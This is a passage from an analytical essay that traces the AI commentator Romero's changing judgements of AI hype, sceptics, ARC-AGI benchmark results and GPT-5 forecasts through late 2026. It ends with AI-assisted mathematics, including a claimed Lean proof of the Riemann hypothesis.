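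He asks the reader to imagine a friend with a magic wand that can supposedly do anyone's job. You wave it and it produces a mediocre document, like the work of a student who has skimmed the Wikipedia page on your profession. Your friend insists you're doing it wrong and perhaps need the better wand for $20 a month. You decide it's just a stick. When the media and half the technology industry keep calling it magic, you try again, it fails again, and you begin to suspect a conspiracy. Romero thinks only the heaviest users have experiences that match the hype.

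Romero gives five reasons why people's experiences with AI differ. The first is which part of their job they hand to it. A lawyer who has AI draft briefs and then applies twenty years of judgement gets a lot from it, while one who tests it on the subtlest question will call it overhyped. The second is disposition, because some people try another approach after a failure and others stop. The third is a background in software, which teaches people to rephrase a request or break it into pieces. The fourth is geography, since everyone in San Francisco talks about AI, while in Madrid, where Romero lives, people mostly just read about it. The fifth is identity. Some people need their own craft to be something AI can't do, and Romero admits that he used to feel this way about writing.

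He offers no data, but it is plausible that people who persist get better results, which encourages them to continue, so small initial differences grow. Researchers could test this by giving some sceptics a month of guided practice on their own work and comparing them with sceptics who only read arguments.

The five factors don't work equally well. Romero expects familiarity with software to bring people closer to the enthusiasts, but Dash (2025), in *The Majority AI View*, reports that very few technology workers agree with the hype and that most hold moderate views, though he gives no count. All five factors also concern the person who uses the tool, but AI can waste the time of people who never use it. Researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but does little to advance the task (Fortune, 2025). The sender may sincerely report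 that AI saved an hour, while someone else has to fix the work. Romero (2025), in *The Naivete of AI-Driven Productivity*, described a colleague who receives such a document, researches what is wrong with it, arranges meetings about it and finally redoes the work.

A larger difficulty is that some scepticism doesn't come from disappointment. The journalist Derek Thompson had asked sceptics what would change their minds about AI. Romero thought the question had no real answer, because people judge arguments by their private experience. Chollet is a clear counterexample. He designed a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, which are easy for people but were very hard for language models. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% on the first version, and that December o3 scored 75.7%. In a statement that Willison (2024) quoted, Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase"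 and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating.

Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, still held to the wider objection that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts a model into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. In July the best score was 7.8%, and Romero, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that there would be no AGI until models had mastered every version of the test. He was by then a devoted user who called the new models incredible, but he accepted Chollet's technical objection.

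Two months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, admitted that it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. It called the result meaningful progress but not AGI. It had said at the test's launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, though some will still think it has changed its standard.

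Chollet may still be right that scaling alone isn't enough. A scientist quoted in Science Media Centre España's *Reacción a "OpenAI’s new Astra model"* described Astra as neurosymbolic, meaning it combines a neural network with symbolic methods, and concluded that it couldn't be AGI. If the description is right, it supports Chollet's claim. But the scientist's conclusion doesn't follow, because how engineers build a system doesn't settle what it can do.

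Romero's argument does apply to the tests in one respect, because even under controlled conditions, results depend heavily on how people use the model. Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. With ARC Prize's standard setup, in which the model carries forward only its own notes, the best score was 62.7%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings open to every customer and rules out anything custom-made for the test. The testers publish these conditions, so others can argue about them, whereas people in Romero's shared forum can't see what their opponents typed.

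Mitchell's objection is even further from the disappointed friend's. She asks what a test measures, and satisfying conversations, however many, wouldn't answer that. Neither would a high score, which makes her position harder to refute than Chollet's. She would need to say which measurements she would accept, and she is working on better methods.

### The case for the critics

Romero at least tries to understand the people he disagrees with. Other writers have been quicker to dismiss them, which the critics say does harm. In late 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided people into those who think AI is "real and dangerous" and those who think it is "fake and sucks". In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, the critic Paris Marx replied that AI can be both bad at a task and dangerous. Marx recalled that Newton had regretted keeping an open mind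 about cryptocurrency, on which readers lost money. Marx also argued that credulous coverage of Uber in the 2010s had helped the company erode workers' rights and taxi regulation before the public paid attention.

The Uber case is the stronger one, because Uber's app worked and critics were warning about what the company would do with it. A journalist who waits for proof that a technology fails will miss much of what critics have to say. But being right about cryptocurrency is poor evidence about AI. Marx also saw little reason to expect generative AI to keep improving exponentially, and advances since then, including Astra's, have made that kind of doubt risky too.

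Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, go further and criticise the critics' use of the word "hype". Calling a tool hype is a technical claim that it can't do what its sellers promise. They argue that AI is also a set of political projects, and that ending the exaggeration would solve almost none of the problems. Propagandists can use cheap text and images even when the quality is poor. The US State Department has used AI to scan social media posts and cancel visas. A system like that will flag the wrong people, but those mistakes may serve the policy because they frighten others into silence.

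Their third case is wages. An employer can hold pay down by threatening to replace workers, even if the replacement is worse, as long as it is cheap enough. Blix and Glimmer compare this with fast fashion and IKEA furniture, which took over markets with lower quality at much lower prices. They think the threat is aimed at workers and the advertising at investors, which is close to Romero's own view of whom hype is for. They get some unexpected support from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fortune quotes as saying that large companies use AI as a "silver bullet excuse" for cuts that really reflect overhiring during the pandemic. The same article cites an Oxford Economics estimate that layoffs blamed on AI made up only 4.5% of US job losses, but that figure doesn't measure how the threat affects the pay of people who keep their jobs.

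Blix and Glimmer's argument still depends partly on what AI can do. How far AI can push wages down depends on how good a substitute it is, and their forecast of cheap, mediocre products may underestimate it. They also claim that models are inherently unable to tell text from the world, which is hard to reconcile with a model that works out the rules of unfamiliar games and wins them. Romero would probably place them among the ideological critics whom he thinks readers can ignore. But his usual answer to dismissals, that the models really are capable, doesn't address their questions about who controls AI and who pays for it, which become more urgent if AI does everything its makers promise.

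## How did his judgement of the models change as they improved?

In April 2021, a few months after the sign-language start-up laid him off, Romero published *5 Reasons Why I Left the AI Industry*. He reprinted it in The Algorithmic Bridge in about October 2024 (a reader put the gap at three and a half years), with new comments on each reason. He doubted that the essay would still resonate with anyone, including himself.

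His first reason had been that AI might not live up to the hype. In 2021 he had quoted Gary Marcus, who doubted that existing techniques could go much further, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who wanted to throw everything away and start again. By 2024 he thought events had supported the view of OpenAI's Sam Altman and the computer scientist Richard Sutton that more computing power would keep improving AI. Progress had surprised him as much as AlphaGo had, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016. He kept the first reason only as a truism, since by definition nothing lives up to hype.

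He largely withdrew the second reason, that AI loses its magic from the inside, and called it "more of a tantrum out of broken expectations than anything else". In 2021 he had complained that the work consisted of preparing data so that a model could say "It's a cat". Now he thought that the results justified the drudgery and that the top labs were more ambitious than ever. He admitted to some gatekeeping in the third reason, that everyone could do AI, but still saw little scientific satisfaction in building models one doesn't understand.

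Romero changed his mind least about the fifth reason, that the future of AI would include the brain. He still thought researchers shouldn't ignore the brain, and he called current AI an alien intelligence rather than a primitive form of ours. But he now said he had been mistaken to expect AI to teach him about the human mind. He also no longer thought the models were very stupid.

The fourth reason matters most for his later judgements. In 2021 he wrote that we may never achieve AGI. In 2024 he wrote that we will, though he didn't know when or how, and recalled that he had been playing devil's advocate in the earlier essay. That explains the word "never", but in 2021 he also stated flatly that AGI wouldn't come any time soon, and gave this as a reason for his fading interest. His view on timing changed less. In 2024 he still didn't think AGI was imminent, but he thought it was closer than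 he had expected it to be by then.

He also thought deep learning (training large neural networks on data) wouldn't be enough by itself. OpenAI had just released o1, its first reasoning model, which he called closer to something truly new but "still not it". He relied on François Chollet, who thought o1 had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning. o3 came about two months later, and in the statement Willison quoted, Chollet credited it with an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown. Romero's case against o1 didn't apply to o3, although Chollet still thought AGI needed new ideas.

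### GPT-5, before and after

Romero had been making forecasts about GPT-5 since his April 2024 essay *GPT-5* (Romero, 2024). He bet that OpenAI would release GPT-4.5, or some other preview, that summer and GPT-5 after the US election, probably around the company's developer conference in November. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, nine months later than he expected, so the bet failed.

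Altman had said the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be as big as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Romero considered three things this could mean: a similar rise in test scores, a similar increase in size and computing power, or a similar impression on users. A tenfold increase in size would have given GPT-5 about 18 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Romero leaned towards the third meaning, which implied that even heavy users would be impressed, but he acknowledged that Altman might just be hyping his next product.

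His expectations were lower by early August 2025, a month after he said he had lost trust in the industry. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5*, published days before the release, he said he was excited and wanted the model to be good, but he expected people to react with "unfair disappointment". He predicted that GPT-5 would raise the ceiling, the hardest things a model can do, which few people other than, say, world-class mathematicians can check. He thought the floor, how badly a model still fails at ordinary tasks, would hardly move. He expected GPT-5 to keep inventing facts, break down in long or unusual tasks, leave the second and third ARC-AGI tests unsolved and prove too unreliable for most workplaces.

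The distinction explains how an expert and an office worker can disagree about the same model without either being wrong. The word "unfair" is harder to defend, because Romero blamed the impossible expectations on overhype from OpenAI and the AI community. A customer disappointed by a good model may be judging it unfairly but still be right to blame the company that oversold it.

Romero also called three common beliefs at least partly false, including the belief that GPT-4.5 had failed. He wrote that it had failed commercially, because it was slow and expensive, but not technically. Citing The Information, he explained that OpenAI had tried to build a large model that could both reason and chat, and had meant to call it GPT-5. Reasoning ability dropped sharply when the engineers turned such models into chatbots, so they released a model without reasoning ability as GPT-4.5. Most people would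 call that a technical failure, and Romero half conceded this by calling GPT-4.5 the by-product of one. His better point was that a disappointing product is weak evidence of what a lab can do internally.

His argument about scaling laws was stronger. Making the basic models larger was bringing smaller gains, which the press had reported as the end of scaling. Romero answered that labs had started to scale the computing a model uses while it works through a problem. This worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and training can reward correct ones. He accepted that jumps like those from GPT-2 to GPT-4 might never return, and that critics could still reasonably argue that language models have the wrong architecture.

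The third belief, that OpenAI was falling behind, was partly his own. On 1 July he had published *OpenAI Is in Trouble (For Real This Time)*, and he still stood by its argument about departing staff. But OpenAI had 700 million weekly users and annualised revenue of $12 billion, so it didn't seem to him to be falling behind.

OpenAI presented GPT-5 as expert-level intelligence for everyone, and Altman compared using it to talking to someone with a PhD in any subject. Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. Ten days after the release, Romero wrote in The Algorithmic Bridge that GPT-5 was neither as bad as its detractors said nor as good as OpenAI's staff said. He thought its quality mattered less than its purpose, which was to cut costs and win new users, especially in India. OpenAI gave $20 subscribers more messages with GPT-5's reasoning mode than they had with o3, and he took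 this as a sign that the new model was smaller and cheaper to run.

GPT-5 also had a router, a component that decides which version of the model should answer each question. Most people didn't know that the versions differed, and under 1% of free users had been using a reasoning model on a given day. After the release the figure was 7%, according to Altman, which surprised Romero more than any other fact about GPT-5. The change is good evidence for distinguishing what a model can do from what people actually see it do. OpenAI had increased the share of free users who used reasoning at least sevenfold by changing a default, but 93% still didn't use it on a given day.

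Romero now saw a higher floor, with fewer invented facts, "but hardly a higher ceiling". Two weeks earlier he had forecast the opposite, and the free part of the essay doesn't mention the reversal. The two judgements are partly compatible, because a floor can rise and still be embarrassingly low. His forecast about the ARC-AGI tests also held, since even GPT-5.5, released the following spring, scored only 0.43% on the third. But judged by his later account, he had got the direction of the main change wrong.

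A forecast in the same essay was less accurate. Romero expected the industry to "stabilize shortly", with OpenAI advancing the state of the art only as far as it could also cut running costs and gain consumers. Within a year, OpenAI's models were solving open problems in mathematics. Lower costs may even have helped. OpenAI said the computing needed to find ten such solutions in the summer of 2026 cost about $2,000 at its public prices.

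### "Near-AGI" in April, "quite far" in July

Romero promised in *20 Predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) to be more specific than before so that readers could hold him accountable, but only paying subscribers can read the list. His free essays from 2026 are less systematic, and their estimates of how close AGI is don't always agree.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. It gave access only to selected partners who would repair the flaws. Romero (2026) wrote in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* that a company which forgoes so much revenue must have a good reason. He called Mythos a "narrow superintelligence", meaning it was superhuman at one thing, and asked whether readers had really expected Anthropic to sell "near-AGI models" by monthly subscription. By September he was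 telling readers to try GPT-6 Astra once OpenAI opened it to the public. He thought it better than anything before it, and its planned public release weakened his earlier suggestion that such powerful models would not be sold that way.

A week after the Mythos essay, in *Why You Can’t Trust Anthropic Anymore* (2026), he wrote that the leading labs were deep in recursive self-improvement, meaning their models help build the next ones. His evidence was that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 only two and a half months after Opus 4.6, which is weak support because a company can shorten that interval by making smaller updates.

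Romero reported somewhat better evidence in a July essay. OpenAI had said on a livestream that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three versions of its new model, had "autonomously post-trained" another version, Luna. (Post-training is the later stage that turns a basic model into a usable product.) This gives Romero's claim some support, but it is OpenAI's account of its own product, and one model training another doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

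The July essay was mainly about the ARC-AGI tests. Sol scored 7.8% on the third version, about 18 times GPT-5.5's score, but people reliably scored above 90%. Romero wrote that "we are still quite far from AGI," three months after calling Mythos near-AGI. He gave no year with either judgement. A model can be extraordinary at finding software flaws and poor at unfamiliar games, so both observations may be right, but the two labels conflict.

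Romero noted that extending the trend would put the test's third version within reach by the end of the year, but he presented this as the sort of thing AI enthusiasts do with charts, not as his own forecast. He argued that GPT-5.6 already understood the games but failed to remember and carry out its plans. Reaching 50% would therefore depend on scaffolding, the software around a model that stores its notes and manages its work, rather than on more intelligence.

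OpenAI soon supported this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, which reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could retain its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. With those settings, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official setup. But better scaffolding was only part of the answer. Astra, a better model, passed Romero's 50% mark without it, scoring 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup.

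GPT-5.6 had already passed 90% on the first two versions, so once Astra beat the third, models had beaten every published version. Romero's condition for AGI, that models master all of them, now depended on a fourth that was due in early 2027. The condition may be fair, because if designers can still invent puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines, the machines are missing something. But a condition that includes tests nobody has designed yet can only be used to show that AGI hasn't arrived.

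### Reality as the last benchmark

Romero responded to Astra by changing how he judged the models. In *GPT-6 Astra*, on 4 September, he called the model "too good" and wrote that the only benchmark left was reality. He asked whether it would raise world GDP by 5% or 10% that year, cure disease or write a passable literary essay. He wrote that "the world moves at the speed of meat" and expected no such transformation any time soon, because people and institutions take years to learn how to use a new tool.

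In July he had criticised AI companies for redefining AGI in economic terms, arguing that a construction crane can do economically relevant work too. Two months later his own list included GDP. He was now asking about impact, not AGI, but he also called impact the only valid measure left of how good a model is. His own argument undermines that claim. If slow humans are always the bottleneck, modest growth would reflect their slowness, and a brilliant model and a mediocre one could have the same effect on the statistics for years.

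Romero hadn't used Astra when he praised it. He relied on OpenAI's launch material and early testers' accounts when he wrote that the model could work for days without supervision. Some testers reported something close to that. Latent Space described one main Astra agent that ran 20 to 50 others at once, checked their work, and stopped and restarted them. It compared this job to a junior AI engineer's.

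Astra did less well on tests of ordinary office work. Dreamina's *Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?*, a software vendor's article, cites results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 657 simulated business workflows. Astra scored 68.5% when partly finished work counted, but it completed only 41.6% of the workflows in full without breaking a rule. A small failure rate at each step can produce such a result. If every workflow had ten steps that succeeded or failed independently, a model that got each step right almost 92% of the time would complete 41.6% of the workflows.

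OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Romero had predicted that GPT-5 would be very strong at its best but still let users down at its worst, a description that fits Astra much better than GPT-5. In the podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin reached a similar view. He found the year's progress impressive but less decisive than it looked, because models still struggled with messy real-world work, such as managing a café and shop with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considered the nature of that gap one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

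### Mathematics and the Riemann hypothesis

The models' best work improved fastest in mathematics. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points in the plane. On 10 July a version of GPT-5.6 that anyone could pay for proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in an hour, though its user had told it to spend at least eight. In *The Month AI Conquered Math*, Romero counted several more results that month and asked why AI had conquered mathematics before other serious disciplines.

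His answer returns to the point he made before GPT-5 about checkable answers. Developers can reward a model for a correct proof, and mathematicians have spent centuries writing down exactly how they reason. Nobody can explain as fully in writing how to drive in a screw or why a sentence by Proust is good. Romero thus had the right explanation in August 2025, but he didn't make the forecast that followed from it. That month he listed a solution to the Riemann hypothesis among the things that "not many people care about".

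The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day and found all the steps valid.

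In his 2025 remark, Romero was describing what a new ChatGPT user in a new market wants, not predicting that a proof would take long. As a statement about customers, it still looks right. The proof made general news, for example in Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026), but few people choose a chatbot for its ability in number theory. A year later he mentioned in passing that math would survive "even after Astra-2 or Astra-3 solves the Riemann hypothesis next year". He got both the company and the year wrong. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), he explained that he had been joking and concluded that he "was not bold enough".

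A more serious claim Romero made in August did fail. The Fields medalist Terence Tao had asked what happens if an AI produces a long proof that nobody understands. "My answer is nothing happens," Romero wrote, because a discovery has value only once people can make sense of it. The Riemann proof is almost exactly the case Tao described. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", yet Romero now wrote that the proof "changes everything".

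The proof did have an immediate effect, which Romero himself described. Many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis no longer need that assumption, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true. His August argument is sounder as a claim about explanation. He quotes Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, who objected that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that this proof doesn't answer that question.

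Romero had also argued in August that AI solves problems but doesn't build theories, and that it tends to find counterexamples instead of proofs. The claim about counterexamples was already doubtful when he wrote it, given the cycle double cover proof, and the Riemann proof makes it much weaker. Whether AI can build theories is still open. He acknowledged that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who now works at OpenAI, regards such distinctions as moving the goalposts. Alpöge and Claude solved a problem that Riemann had posed, so their success doesn't show that a model can pose one like it. Their proof may have required new theory, but mathematicians will have to work that out from 17 million lines of code.
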